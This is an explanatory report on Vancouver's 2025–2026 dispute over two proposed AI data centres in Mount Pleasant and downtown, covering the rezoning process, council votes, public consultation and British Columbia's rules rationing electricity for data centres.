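| Rezoning | City council | Is this use acceptable here? How large and how tall may the building be? |
| Development permit | Director of Planning or Development Permit Board | What is the detailed design? How will the owner handle parking, power, cooling, noise and water? |
| Building permit | City staff | Do the construction plans and the heating and cooling systems meet the rules? |
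| Occupancy | City staff | Has the owner built and connected what the city required? |

Councillors vote before most of the technical information arrives. Developers have a fair reason to prefer this order, since detailed engineering is expensive and would be wasted if council rejected the land use. The drawback for residents is that officials decide most questions about noise and air quality after the elected council has agreed to the project.

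Council does not have to vote on a data centre that the zoning already allows. The Director of Planning approved a three-storey data storage building of about 49,700 square feet on industrial land elsewhere in the city, and the city issued its development permit on 25 February 2026, according to the City of Vancouver's *3448 Cornett Rd*. WZMH Architects, which drew up the Mount Pleasant plans, also made this application.

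### Why the notices said "bulk data storage"

The city published a webpage about the Mount Pleasant application on 12 December 2025. It put up a sign at the site on 22 January 2026 and mailed about 2,900 postcards four days later. Its public materials called the proposed use "Bulk Data Storage" and did not mention AI. Haché, of No AI Vancouver, told Vancity Lookout that the early description was "very short and kind of vague" and did not suggest a large increase in electricity use or a need for cooling.

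The city replied, accurately, that this was the established zoning category and that a rezoning does not distinguish between kinds of data. The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818) Text Amendment* (2023), a staff report on the downtown site, gives the by-law's definition of the use as "the storage of information on operating data servers" in an enclosed building. But an AI data centre mainly runs calculations, and the same category covers both a small archive of records and a building full of GPUs that draws far more power.

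The city could have used the legal term and added a sentence about the expected load, which Westbank put at up to 40 MW in its application. Even Ethan Plant, a software engineer who supported the rezoning, called the label "unusually vague" in a letter to council that the city published. Seven weeks after a federal minister helped announce the project, staff still did not describe it as an AI data centre in their 30 June report.

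Someone who works next door to the site wrote to council in July that the applicant had used the comments section of the city's webpage to confirm the AI use. If the applicant was replying to a question from the winter, residents who checked the comments could have learned of the AI use months before the announcement.

The online comment form was open from December to May, according to the City of Vancouver, and a separate question-and-answer period ran from 28 January to 10 February. One Mount Pleasant resident, who learned of the proposal from the sign, told Vancity Lookout that the two-week comment period was too short, but only the question-and-answer period was that short. The longer comment period was little help to residents who learned about the AI data centre only from the May announcement, because the form closed that month.

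### The staff report on Mount Pleasant

The planning department recommended approval. The site's existing industrial zoning, I-1A, does not allow data centres, so staff proposed replacing it with a CD-1 (comprehensive development) district, with rules written for one property.

Their main reason was that the city's official development plan sets the land aside for industry and employment, and the zoning by-law classes data storage as an industrial use. The more detailed Broadway Plan, which covers this part of the city, had not anticipated site-specific rezonings in the area, but staff found the proposal "broadly consistent" with it in height, density and use.

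They also argued that a data centre would suit the local cluster of digital media, biomedical and high-tech companies. This argument was weaker because those companies bring workers to the neighbourhood, where the Broadway Plan aims to increase job space, while a data centre needs few staff.

The draft zoning would limit the building's height to 20 metres and its restaurant space to 500 square metres, but would not limit its electricity use. The 40 MW figure appears only in an explanatory note. If an operator later installed more powerful equipment in the same rooms, it would need more power from BC Hydro but not new zoning.

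Planners measure density by floor space ratio (FSR), the total floor area divided by the land area. Westbank applied for an FSR of 3.0, which allows about 8,300 square metres on this plot. Staff estimated that the project needed an FSR of up to 4.2, or about 11,600 square metres.

The difference comes from the underground levels, not from any proposal to enlarge the building. The city excludes parking from its floor area calculation but counts data storage and the equipment that serves it. Staff could not give an exact figure without detailed floor plans.

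City staff told Westbank that 3.0 was too low for the project and that they would support 4.2. The draft by-law kept 3.0 because Westbank had requested it. If the final design exceeded 3.0, Westbank would have to apply for an amendment at the development permit stage. Plant, who wanted the project to go ahead, wrote that the gap between the two figures was "not a minor clerical difference" and asked council to resolve it before enacting the by-law.

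**Development charges.** Staff expected the city to collect nothing in development cost levies or under a separate charge on commercial projects. Sarah Foot of Mount Pleasant objected to the missing levies in a letter to council. Under the standard rules, both charges apply to added floor area, and Westbank estimated that it was adding none. At an FSR of 4.2, the project would add about 3,300 square metres and owe the standard charges on that area.

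Staff did not estimate that sum. In 2023, the owner of the downtown site offered $295,425 for an extra 1,592 square metres, or about $186 per square metre. The same rate in Mount Pleasant would produce roughly $600,000, though rates differ between areas. That is small for a project of this kind, and a charge based on floor area is a poor fit for a building whose main demand on the city is for electricity.

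### The condition that could stop the project

Most of the conditions in the staff report cover routine matters such as garbage storage, street trees, sewer connections and improving the café's frontage with planters, murals or patio seating. The condition on waste heat is much more demanding, because the rezoning cannot take effect unless Westbank meets it.

Before the by-law could be enacted, Westbank would have to give the city a study by qualified professionals covering how much heat the computers would produce, at what temperature and when, and what equipment could deliver it to the city's Neighbourhood Energy Utility (NEU). The general manager of engineering services would then decide whether there was a "viable path". Without one, staff wrote, the by-law "must not proceed to enactment".

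Westbank would need a viable plan, signed agreements securing the heat supply, and any approval required under provincial utilities law. The system would have to work before anyone occupied the building, and the obligation would last for the building's life or until the data storage use permanently ended. The owner would pay for the equipment, and the NEU could not recover the cost through its customers' rates.

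Telus's withdrawal does not remove these requirements, because staff applied the condition to the landowner. Westbank would need a workable plan for the heat regardless of who ran the computers.

However, the condition sets no minimum amount of heat. The cooling system would have to give the NEU priority whenever the network could accept heat, but at its present size the network could use only a fraction of what a full building would produce. One official would judge whether the plan was viable and, with the agreement of the city's director of legal services, could allow exceptions to the rule that the owner pays.

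Staff also did not require Westbank to publish the study. Plant asked for a public summary and for annual reports on the heat actually delivered, which would let residents check the developer's most prominent environmental promise. He pointed out that installing the equipment is different from "meaningfully heating the neighbourhood".

### What residents told the city

Staff counted about 579 submissions by 18 June.

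| Type | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Online comment forms | 289 | 275 opposed, 3 in support, 11 mixed |
| Questions in the two-week period | 3 | Not applicable |
| Emails, phone calls and other messages | 287 | Staff gave no breakdown |

Of the people who filled in the form, 95 percent opposed the rezoning. Like the petitions, the forms do not measure opinion across the neighbourhood, but the totals show how much interest grew. The sign and nearly 2,900 postcards drew three questions in the winter, and by June the city had received hundreds of messages. Staff did not say when most of them arrived, but it was probably in May and June, given the timing of the announcement.

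Residents wrote again in July, after council had scheduled a hearing. The City of Vancouver published 33 pages of opposition letters from a single week, and three letters in support. Many opponents wrote about water, noise, power bills and housing. Some repeated claims that do not apply to this project, including that such centres waste as much water as a city like Vancouver consumes. Others asked questions that the application had not answered. The person who works next door noted that the applicant had promised to minimise water use and noise, and asked, "But what does that mean?"

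The supporters' arguments also varied in quality. One of the three wrote that Vancouver needed more buildings to keep housing affordable, although this project contains no housing. Plant's letter was the most useful on either side because he supported the rezoning but also listed what he thought the developer should have to prove.

### Why staff recommended a hearing

Council did not have to hold a hearing. Section 559.02(3) of the Vancouver Charter, the provincial law that sets out the city's powers, lets council decide a rezoning at an ordinary meeting if the proposal fits the relevant official development plans.

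The law did not guarantee a hearing, but staff recommended one because residents had sent so many comments. The first concern in the staff summary of those comments was that there might not be a hearing.

The exemption makes sense if people had a fair chance to debate such projects when council adopted the plan. That is doubtful here, because the plan designates the site for industry in general, and few people reading it would have expected an office building to become a 40 MW data centre.

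Council set the hearing for 23 July, but cancelled it two days beforehand and sent the report back for more consultation. On 27 November, Dellplain (2026) reported in *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns of Vancouver’s looming AI data* that the next round was still to come and that the city hoped to set guidelines for bulk data storage.

### Did staff answer the concerns?

Staff replied to most objections in one sentence each. On energy, they wrote that BC Hydro oversees the supply and price of electricity and has policies on connecting data centres. BC Hydro is the responsible body, but the reply does not tell residents whether there is enough power or who would pay to upgrade the grid. As a practical remedy, Plant suggested requiring written confirmation of the utility arrangements before the city issued permits.

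When residents asked how much water the building would use, staff cited the building by-law's requirements for recirculating cooling water but did not give a figure. Recirculation prevents an operator from running tap water through the building once and sending it down the drain, but it does not prevent evaporation from a cooling tower.

The reply about noise was that the city's noise by-law regulates industrial sites. Staff proposed listing the property in the by-law's "Intermediate Zone", but did not give the decibel limits that would apply. Plant wanted the developer to model the noise with all the fans, transformers and generators running, show that the building would comply at night, and pay for repairs if it turned out louder than predicted.

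The city's general defence was that these details come later. But staff demanded a detailed engineering study of waste heat before the rezoning took effect, so they could have asked for a noise study and a water estimate on the same schedule. They may have given heat priority because the city owns the network that would receive it, but neighbours have at least as strong an interest in noise.

Some of the staff's other answers were better. For example, they told people who wanted homes on the site that it is protected industrial land, where city policy does not support housing.

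Several residents objected to the organisations that might use the computers. Staff replied that the city has no policy on businesses with contentious clients. Plant agreed that a rezoning hearing was not "an effective customer-screening mechanism", since customers come and go. The project has since lost Telus, its intended operator, which supports his point. Staff did not reply to complaints that the data centre would bring few jobs or harm the character of the neighbourhood.

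### What had the city approved downtown?

Council rezoned the larger site long before Telus announced its plans. It held a hearing on the original office scheme in October 2020 and enacted the zoning on 21 June 2022, according to the site's by-law, the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818)* (2022).

In 2023 the owner, Creative Energy, applied to add bulk data storage to the permitted uses and to enlarge the space for its steam plant. The shape of the building would not change. Staff noted that data storage usually belongs in industrial areas, but supported it here because the servers' heat could help supply the plant. They wrote that the new use could go "throughout the building", not just in a server room beneath the offices. Their analysis contained no estimate of electricity or water use.

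The city mailed 3,638 postcards and received six comments, five in support and one mixed. The City of Vancouver's *Public Hearing Minutes* (2023) for 28 September record no letters or speakers. Council approved the change unanimously, less than half an hour after closing the speakers list on the previous item. It enacted the change on 27 February 2024.

People had little reason to object in 2023, because the proposal was for an office tower that might contain servers and nobody had announced a 100 MW AI data centre. As a result, the larger project already has permission for its main use, while the smaller one has faced most of the scrutiny. Council's 2023 conditions cover a cash contribution and public art. Neither they nor the by-law require the owner to recover heat from the servers, so heat recovery downtown remains a promise unless the city adds a requirement later.

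| | Mount Pleasant | Downtown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the zoning allow a data centre? | No; Westbank applied in September 2025 | Yes, since February 2024 |
| Hearing on data storage | Set for 23 July 2026, then called off | Held on 28 September 2023 |
| Duty to deliver waste heat | Proposed by staff | None in the 2023 conditions |
| Development permit for the data centre | Still needed | Still needed |

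The construction visible at the downtown site is an underground structure for parking, the new steam plant and the entertainment pavilion, rather than the data centre itself, according to Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot for Westbank's stalled downtown Vancouver office* (2026). The staff report in the City of Vancouver's *720 Beatty St* concerns a development permit for the earlier office and retail buildings. By 23 July 2026, Westbank had not filed an application for the 10-storey data centre, according to Daily Hive.

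Westbank may not need another rezoning. The by-law allows about 638,000 square feet on the main part of the site, and the data centre would take up 400,000, leaving room for the steam plant. The height limit is 63.4 metres, which would allow more than six metres for each of the 10 storeys. The building would probably fit within that limit, but Westbank has not published its exact height.

Westbank's data centre would still need a development permit, a building permit and enough electricity. Allied Properties, a real estate trust that has lent Westbank money for the site, said early in 2026 that BC Hydro had committed 39 MW, less than half of the eventual 100 MW. Council would also have to approve the new "form of development", meaning the building's size, shape and position. That gives councillors another vote on the project, but on the building's design, not its use, which an earlier council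 had already accepted.

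## How did Vancouver's council and mayor respond?

Mayor Ken Sim supported the two data centres from the start, and in July 2026 his party used its majority on council to defeat a plan to assess their effects before approving them. Six days later, council put off the Mount Pleasant hearing. In November, a newly elected council voted unanimously for much the same assessment.

### The parties and their positions

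Vancouver's council consists of a mayor and ten councillors, who all represent the whole city. In July, Sim and six councillors belonged to ABC, giving the centre-right party seven of the 11 votes. The other four councillors were Lucy Maloney of OneCity, Sean Orr of COPE, Pete Fry of the Greens and Rebecca Bligh of Vote Vancouver, as Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council kills Villages Plan after fierce public backlash* shows. OneCity and COPE are on the left.

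In May, Sim appeared with Telus and argued that AI applications would need computing inside cities. The July minutes record his votes but no further reasons. His ABC colleagues said little about the merits of the data centres. Brian Montague and Lisa Dominato spoke or wrote about the hearing's timing, and Mike Klassen promoted the technology industry more generally.

Maloney wanted the city to assess large data centres before deciding on them because "current regulations simply haven't caught up", according to a OneCity release quoted in Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres*. She did not oppose data centres outright, and said city governments should be neither "unquestioning cheerleaders for AI or any tech advance, nor immovable naysayers" (Dellplain, in *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*). She thought ABC was too quick to adopt new technology,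 citing its approval of sidewalk delivery robots and Sim's failed attempt to convert some city reserves to Bitcoin.

Orr's position was close to Maloney's, although his party wanted a moratorium. He told The Martlet that his biggest concern was the lack of a regulatory framework for assessing data centres. He tended to agree with Emily Lowan, the provincial Green leader, that stronger regulation was needed, and wanted "strong assurance that we aren't sacrificing our water and environment to corporate interests."

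Fry and Bligh are harder to place because only their votes are on record.

### How each party voted in July

The votes below come from Vancouver City Council's *Council Meeting Minutes, July 14, 16 and 21, 2026* (2026) and, for 15 July, from its *Report to Council* (2026). The minutes list only members who opposed a motion, abstained or were absent, so the table counts everyone else as in favour.

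| Party | 14 July: send Mount Pleasant to a hearing | 15 July: Maloney's assessment plan | 15 July: Klassen's technology hub | 21 July: return Mount Pleasant to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (Sim and six councillors) | 7 for | 7 against | 5 for, 2 absent | 6 for, Sim absent |
| OneCity (Maloney) | Abstained | For | Against | For |
| COPE (Orr) | Against | For | Against | For |
| Greens (Fry) | Against | Absent | Absent | For |
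| Vote Vancouver (Bligh) | For | For | Absent | For |
| **Result** | Passed 8–2 | Lost 3–7 | Passed 5–2 | Passed 10–0 |

### 14 July: council schedules a hearing

Maloney first tried to send the Mount Pleasant application to the next day's committee meeting, and Bligh seconded her. Councillors were due to consider Maloney's motion on data centres at that meeting, so they could have discussed the project and the proposed rules together. All seven ABC members voted against the referral.

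Dominato then moved to send the application, which staff had recommended approving, to a public hearing, and council agreed. The vote did not approve the project, but a decision could come at the hearing on 23 July, nine days later.

Fry and Orr voted no, although many opponents of the project wanted to be heard. The minutes do not record their reasons, but Orr likely voted no because the hearing would have come before the city had any framework for judging the project.

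The City of Vancouver's *Roundup of Business at City Council* (2026) lists the application among items that council held over to later meetings, but the minutes and Daily Hive both date the vote to 14 July.

### 15 July: the assessment plan fails and the technology hub passes

The main clause of Maloney's motion asked staff to report urgently on how to create a "Data Centre Public Impact Requirement". Before a rezoning or permit, an applicant would have had to commission a third party to assess:

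- water use, greenhouse gas emissions and possible air pollution
- noise and heat, and measures to reduce the effects, including heat recovery
- the number of jobs compared with other industrial uses of the land

Maloney also wanted to hold developers to their promises through a special business licence that would require data centres to publish their water use, power use and noise levels every year. Under another clause, staff would consider larger contributions from developers to public amenities.

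Other clauses would have directed staff to review whether the noise by-law dealt properly with continuous and low-pitched sound. Staff would also have compared noise complaints before and after existing buildings, including one at 175 West Cordova Street, were converted into data centres. This could have given Mount Pleasant residents some local evidence about noise.

The final clause concerned Westbank's two projects. Staff were to report on the assessment, the enforcement options and the public contributions before council scheduled any decision on Mount Pleasant. They were also to suggest ways to apply the same rules to the downtown site before the city issued a permit. Daily Hive called the motion a pause. The pause had no fixed length and would have delayed the Mount Pleasant decision only until staff reported.

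Twenty-one people spoke to the committee, all in support of the motion. The seven ABC members then voted it down. Their reasons are uncertain because the minutes do not record the debate, and Dellplain's article quotes Maloney but no ABC councillor.

ABC may have opposed Maloney's data centre motion because its final clause would have made it impossible to hold the Mount Pleasant hearing on 23 July, the date ABC had voted for the day before. But the majority could have removed that clause and kept the rest. At the same meeting, ABC members rewrote Maloney's motion on childcare, and sent her motion on temporary shade and Orr's on the waterfront to staff. They rejected the data centre motion outright, which suggests that they did not want the new requirement, or at least not then.

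Council passed Klassen's motion earlier the same day, asking staff to study how Vancouver could establish a "flagship physical innovation hub", a building where start-ups, investors and researchers would work together. The models for the hub included Station F in Paris and Newlab in New York. Staff were to report by the second quarter of 2027 on locations, funding and management, and to look at whether a $400-million provincial investment account could help pay for it.

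Maloney told Dellplain that she voted against the hub because the city's budget was tight and the technology industry was already well financed. She thought the motion made a business case but did not secure enough public benefit.

Dellplain presented the two motions as evidence of a deepening divide over technology. The votes partly support that, since only Maloney and Orr opposed the hub and both wanted the data centre assessment. However, a centre for start-ups has little in common with a data centre, so a councillor could consistently have supported both motions. Klassen's motion did not mention data centres.

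### 21 July: council reverses itself

Dominato began the reversal by proposing to move the Mount Pleasant hearing to a later date, citing about 579 submissions, many registered speakers and a very heavy agenda. She argued in her motion that council should hear people "under conditions that permit thoughtful presentations".

She withdrew that motion after council decided that it should first rescind its 14 July vote. She then moved to reconsider that vote, and later tried to withdraw this motion too. Five councillors opposed the withdrawal, which was enough to block it because only ten members were present. Council then voted unanimously to reopen the 14 July decision.

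Montague, seconded by Orr, then moved to send the application back to staff for further consultation. Every councillor present agreed. Sim was on leave for personal reasons that day. The application would need another council vote before it could go to a hearing, and Phan Nay reported that this would not happen until after the October election.

### Public pressure or a crowded agenda?

COPE's Solomon Yi-Kieran, then a candidate for council, called the delay a win for "people power and public pressure". Lowan told The Martlet that it showed "the hunger for community consultation".

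Orr told The Martlet that the public had succeeded in delaying the hearing, but that "it really came down to fortunate timing". He explained that council had not sat during the FIFA World Cup, which Vancouver was helping to host, and that an unusual number of applications had piled up. Montague also cited time, telling Phan Nay that the delay "gives council time to do council business".

The minutes support this account of the agenda. The minutes that council adopted on 14 July include none for meetings between a licence hearing on 10 June and a budget committee meeting on 6 July. Council added or extended reserve meeting time on ten dates in the second half of July, including a Saturday session from 9:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., but the city clerk had warned that the scheduled time fell well short of what council needed. The 15 July committee meeting ran until 10 p.m. without finishing its business,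 and council had to deal with the committee's decisions on 28 July, according to Vancouver City Council's *Council Meeting Minutes, July 28 and 29, 2026* (2026).

But a full agenda cannot be the whole explanation, because councillors already knew about it on 14 July. They discussed the shortage of time at the meeting where they sent the application to a hearing, and the staff report they had at that meeting gave the number of submissions. Over the following week, people continued to sign up to speak and COPE prepared its members to attend. The 2023 hearing on the downtown site drew no speakers, and a hearing like that would have taken little time even in a busy July.

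The wording of the final motion is further evidence that the opposition mattered. Council may have rescinded the first vote for procedural reasons, but it also ordered more consultation, citing the "extensive and unusually high level of public interest" and the amount of business. If it had needed only time, it could have chosen a later date, as Dominato first suggested.

The approaching election may also have influenced ABC. According to a motion by Fry, Sim announced on 13 July that the party would no longer try to abolish the elected Park Board. After strong public opposition, Sim and all six ABC councillors also voted before the election to cancel the Villages Plan, which would have allowed more apartments and shops in 17 areas. Postponing an unpopular data centre would fit that pattern, but no ABC member gave the election as a reason, so the connection is an inference.

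Opponents probably made the hearing too long to fit easily into July's crowded schedule, which made councillors willing to drop it. Opponents won a delay, but they didn't persuade the majority to accept new rules. On 21 July, no ABC councillor proposed reviving the assessment that the party had rejected six days earlier.

### Data centres in the October election

The delay left the decision to the council that voters would elect on 17 October. Yi-Kieran said this would force parties to make their positions "really clear". Opponents of the project had a receptive audience. In the Simon Fraser University survey that Phan Nay cited, 79 percent of British Columbians said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI had risen from 17 percent in 2024 to 54 percent.

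On 10 September, COPE presented a policy platform on AI that combined its proposed moratorium with regulation of AI in schools and at city hall, Jäger reported.

Orr had already proposed a policy in July on the use of AI by councillors and city employees. It would have prohibited them from entering city information into unapproved AI tools and required them to disclose AI-generated material in advice to council. Sarah Kirby-Yung of ABC used a procedural rule to postpone the motion, which became eligible for the 18 November agenda, after the election.

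TEAM for a Livable Vancouver also backed a moratorium. Voters who wanted stricter rules but not an open-ended ban had another choice in Maloney's proposal for OneCity.

The new council included at least two advocates of a pause: Yi-Kieran, who won a seat, and Maloney, who returned. Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026) described a council with a new make-up and different priorities.

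The data centres' effect on the vote is much harder to measure, because Vancouver residents can vote for up to ten councillors and judge them on housing, taxes, policing and much else. Yi-Kieran campaigned for a moratorium and won, but the moratorium was not necessarily the reason.

In a separate motion for the 18 November meeting, *Restoring Vancouver’s Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, Maloney (2026) wrote that the election results had given council a "clear mandate" to pause initiatives that conflicted with its values. She listed the delivery robot trial among them, blaming it for privatising public space, creating accessibility barriers and affecting local jobs. She did not list the data centres, which she addressed in another motion.

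### The unanimous vote of 18 November

Maloney brought back the assessment plan at the same meeting in November, and every member supported it. ABC's seven votes had defeated the plan in July, but its opponents had since lost their seats or changed their minds. Telus had also left both projects by then, so councillors were no longer voting on the plans of a large local employer, although Westbank still intended to build.

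Maloney argued that data centres strain public infrastructure more than many other industrial businesses do and "create fewer jobs than other industrial uses of the land" (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*). She pointed to the rapid growth of data centres in the United States as a warning.

The motion tells staff to "urgently develop" a requirement for third-party assessments. The list of subjects is almost word for word the one from July, but staff now have to write the requirement, when in July they would have reported on how it might work.

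| | July motion | November motion, as described by Jäger |
|---|---|---|
| Task for staff | Report on how to develop a requirement | Develop the requirement |
| Name | Data Centre Public Impact Requirement | Bulk Data Storage Public Impact Requirement |
| When assessment is due | Before rezoning or permitting | Before rezoning or permitting |
| Separate definition of AI data centres | Not requested | Staff to write one |
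| Mount Pleasant | Key reports due before council schedules a decision | Not mentioned |
| Annual disclosure and larger public contributions | Staff to report on options | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | "Urgently", with no fixed date | "Urgently", with no fixed date |

The new name matches the city's zoning category. Yi-Kieran added an amendment asking staff to define AI data centres separately, which would let the city write clearer public notices than it did for Mount Pleasant.

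Council would also need a definition if it ever wanted to restrict AI data centres without affecting small buildings that store records. Staff could base it on electricity use, which is easier to check than what the computers are doing and is closely related to the heat they produce. A definition based on AI work alone would be harder to enforce because a building's customers can change.

Kris Krüg of the BC + AI Ecosystem Association also spoke, urging council to apply two tests to new data centres: "is the harm acceptable and does the public share in the returns." The assessment should help council judge the harm, but it covers public returns only through its comparison of jobs, unless staff revive the July proposal for larger contributions from developers.

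The assessment has other limitations. The applicant would commission it, so the company seeking approval would probably choose and pay the assessor. The quoted text also sets no maximum for water, noise or emissions, so a poor assessment would not automatically rule out a data centre. Council or city officials would still have to decide whether the effects were acceptable. The city could reduce these problems by approving the assessor and setting limits in the finished requirement.

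### Does the November motion pause anything?

The motion does not impose a moratorium. Jäger's report mentions no halt to applications or construction, although Yi-Kieran had campaigned for one. The motion could still delay projects, because once the requirement exists, developers will have to complete an assessment before rezoning or permitting can begin.

The Mount Pleasant application was already on hold because of the July vote. Westbank applied for that rezoning in September 2025, so it is unclear whether a rule requiring an assessment before a rezoning begins would cover it. The project also needs a development permit, and the city could ask for the assessment at that stage.

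The requirement may matter more downtown, where the zoning already allows a data centre. An assessment at the permit stage would be the city's first formal review of the effects of a 100 MW AI data centre on that site. But Westbank could apply for a permit before staff finish the requirement. Whether the requirement would then apply would depend on how council wrote it and on the city's legal powers.

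Dellplain reported that the next round of consultation on Mount Pleasant was approaching in late November. If it comes before the requirement is ready, residents will again have to comment without an independent estimate of the project's water use, noise or heat.

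## How did the provincial and federal governments respond?

Neither the provincial nor the federal government halted the Vancouver data centres after the marches. The B.C. government pointed to its existing rules, which ration electricity but not water. The federal government kept promoting Canadian data centres. British Columbians had elected a new provincial government by the time Telus withdrew in November.

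### What each government controls

The city decides how owners may use their land, but the province has wider powers. It owns BC Hydro, writes the law on electricity supply and rates, and can amend the Vancouver Charter, which gives the city its authority. It also licenses water taken directly from rivers, lakes and wells, though this matters less in Vancouver, where a data centre would normally buy water from the city.

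The federal government can offer money, buy computing capacity and set national policy on AI and privacy. It also regulates emissions from power plants, which affects data centres that burn gas to generate their own electricity. It does not control zoning or BC Hydro, so Solomon's support in May could not secure a building permit or a power supply.

### The premier's remark about water

Premier David Eby said that the effect on water was a concern and that rules were in place for future data centres, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. The site paraphrased him without giving a date, an occasion or an original source. The article probably appeared within days of the June march, because it describes people walking from the Art Gallery to City Hall on "Saturday" and mentions Stage 3 water restrictions, which began on 8 June. Eby could have made the remark earlier, so it may not have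 been a response to the march.

His two points are hard to reconcile. *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), a guide published in July by the law firm BLG, found little provincial law specific to data centres apart from the rules on electricity. Eby was presumably referring to those rules, which do not limit how much water a data centre uses. The Martlet's *Province plans to cap electricity* reported that critics had raised this gap months earlier, when the province was still preparing the rules.

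The word "future" also left out much of what people were marching against, because BC Hydro had already promised initial power to the Telus project.

None of the reports on the marches quotes Adrian Dix, the energy minister at the time. He had told a news conference on 30 January that the new rules were a response to rising electricity rates in some American states, CFJC Today reported. The province was therefore worried about data centres and power bills before No AI Vancouver existed.

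### How B.C. rations power for data centres

BC Hydro traditionally had to serve any customer who met its conditions, on a first-come, first-served basis. The legislature changed this with Bill 31, the Energy Statutes Amendment Act, which became law on 27 November 2025. It amended the Utilities Commission Act so that the government could limit the power available to data centres and to plants making hydrogen for export. (Phan Nay names the Hydro and Power Authority Act instead, but both BLG and the province cite the Utilities Commission Act.)

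The province gave its reasons in its *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026). It expected these new industries to ask for more power than BC Hydro could supply, and thought they offered "limited socio-economic and/or environmental benefits" compared with electrifying mines, oil and gas operations and liquefied natural gas plants. Many marchers would have agreed with the province that data centres bring few benefits, but might have disagreed with it about who should get the power instead. Chuck Wright, the Mount Pleasant resident who marched, also opposed more investment in liquefied natural gas.

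The limits took effect on 1 February 2026 and will tighten after two years.

| Period | AI data centres | Conventional data centres |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 to February 2028 | 300 MW, plus any power left over from the conventional limit | 100 MW |
| February 2028 to February 2029 | 150 MW, plus any power left over from the conventional limit | 50 MW |

The initial 400 MW is about 2.5 percent of the province's generating capacity, which The Martlet put at 15,953 MW. It is also small by industry standards. In Alberta, two projects received all 1,200 MW available under the grid operator's interim limit, according to BLG.

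The regulation counts a data centre as an AI data centre if at least 10 percent of its electricity goes to AI computing or to the storage and equipment that support it. Vancouver's staff could adopt this definition to meet council's November request for one. Its weakness is that applicants have to declare a building's purpose before they know who all their customers will be.

BC Hydro chooses among projects of 10 MW or more through a competition that it calls the 2026 Call for Demand. Smaller projects follow the ordinary connection process, but a developer cannot avoid the competition by splitting a larger project into phases. No request may exceed 145 MW. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* sets out the steps:

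1. Applicants had to apply by 9 March and provide a financial guarantee of $25,000 for each megawatt requested.
2. BC Hydro checked whether they met its minimum requirements, which included financial capacity and the ability to cut electricity use on 24 hours' notice.
3. It then studied how each shortlisted project could connect to the grid, with results due on 11 August.
4. Applicants had two weeks to revise the price they would pay and how much they would reduce their use when asked.
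5. BC Hydro scored the final bids and planned to announce the results to applicants in mid-September.

The scoring covers the cost to BC Hydro, economic and community benefits, data sovereignty, benefits to First Nations, and the environment. Bidders earn more points by paying more or by offering larger cuts in their electricity use. Every successful bidder must pay at least 10 percent above the standard rate, according to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026).

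A winning project isn't guaranteed a supply of electricity, because it still has to go through the usual connection process. BC Hydro may also allocate less than the full 400 MW. It treats each request as all or nothing, so it will not offer 30 MW to a company that asked for 50 MW.

The government consulted mainly with organisations before it made the regulation. The ministry says it met 29 First Nations, 34 local governments and 33 industry stakeholders. It does not mention any meetings for the general public. After hearing from these groups, it lowered the planned price premium and reduced the cuts in use that successful projects would have to make.

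### Did Telus and Westbank have to compete?

Telus's data centres did not have to compete for their initial power. BC Hydro spokesperson Susie Rieder told Phan Nay in May that the utility had already committed to supplying it and would charge its standard commercial or industrial rates. If Telus wanted more power, it would have to enter the competition and might pay a different rate.

The province's design let projects continue under the old process if they had signed a facilities study agreement to connect to the high-voltage transmission system or paid a design deposit to connect to the local distribution system. In a January release from the Government of British Columbia (2026), Ravi Kahlon, then the jobs minister, defended this exemption as support for projects "already well underway". BC Hydro's chief executive, Charlotte Mitha, said customers needed clarity to have confidence in the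 system.

This argument is reasonable because changing the rules after companies have paid for engineering work would be unfair to them and might discourage other investors. But it also meant that the Telus project bypassed the province's test of public benefit, and BC Hydro never had to compare the project's first stage with other uses of the same electricity. A provincial minister attended the launch two months after the test's application deadline.

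The exempt amount was 85 MW across the three sites. BC Hydro has not published a breakdown, but figures from Allied Properties and Telus suggest one that adds up to this total. Allied, a lender to Westbank, said the utility had committed 39 MW to the downtown site. Telus planned 26 MW for Mount Pleasant and later said that Kamloops would reach 20 MW.

If that breakdown is right, the competition mattered mainly downtown, where a 100 MW building would have needed another 61 MW, about a fifth of the province's limit for AI data centres until 2028. If Telus or Westbank missed the March deadline, they would have had to wait for the next call, expected in early 2028, when 61 MW would be two-fifths of a smaller limit. The Mount Pleasant project could have opened at 26 MW without competing, but reaching the 40 MW in the city's report would have added 14 MW, enough to require a bid.

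Residents could not check any of this. When asked during the application period whether Telus and Bell's announced projects would be treated separately, BC Hydro said it did not comment on particular projects. It may publish the competition's overall results but will keep individual bids private.

Telus's withdrawal leaves it unclear who now holds the 85 MW. Telus presumably keeps the Kamloops share. Allied's statement suggests that the downtown commitment belongs to the site or its owner, in which case Westbank could start building for a new partner without entering the competition. BC Hydro has not confirmed this.

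### Would residents' power bills rise?

When Phan Nay asked whether the data centres would affect people's power bills, Rieder said, "The short answer is no." She acknowledged that AI adds pressure to the system but pointed to the limits on data centres' power, the priority for projects that benefit the province, and the premium that new data centres must pay. BC Hydro also expected to increase its supply by nearly 30 percent through the Site C dam, purchases of new power and energy efficiency.

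However, the project's first 85 MW was exempt from the new process, including its limits, priority system and premium. For that power, Rieder's assurance depended on BC Hydro having enough supply and on the standard rates covering the cost.

Emily Lowan, the B.C. Green leader, said that adding "massive AI factories to the grid" would mean higher bills for working families. COPE's Solomon Yi-Kieran called it "a gamble", The Martlet reported. Opponents also pointed to the United States, where residential bills rose 7.1 percent in 2025, and by up to 20 percent in some states, according to Consumer Reports findings cited by the newspaper. Consumer Reports found that AI data centres were a significant factor, though they account for only part of those increases.

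The American experience does not apply directly to British Columbia because the two systems set electricity prices differently. In PJM, the electricity market that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, power companies sell capacity through auctions. When forecasts of data centre demand push up the auction price, buyers pay more for capacity from both existing and new plants, and the increase can reach household bills within a year or two.

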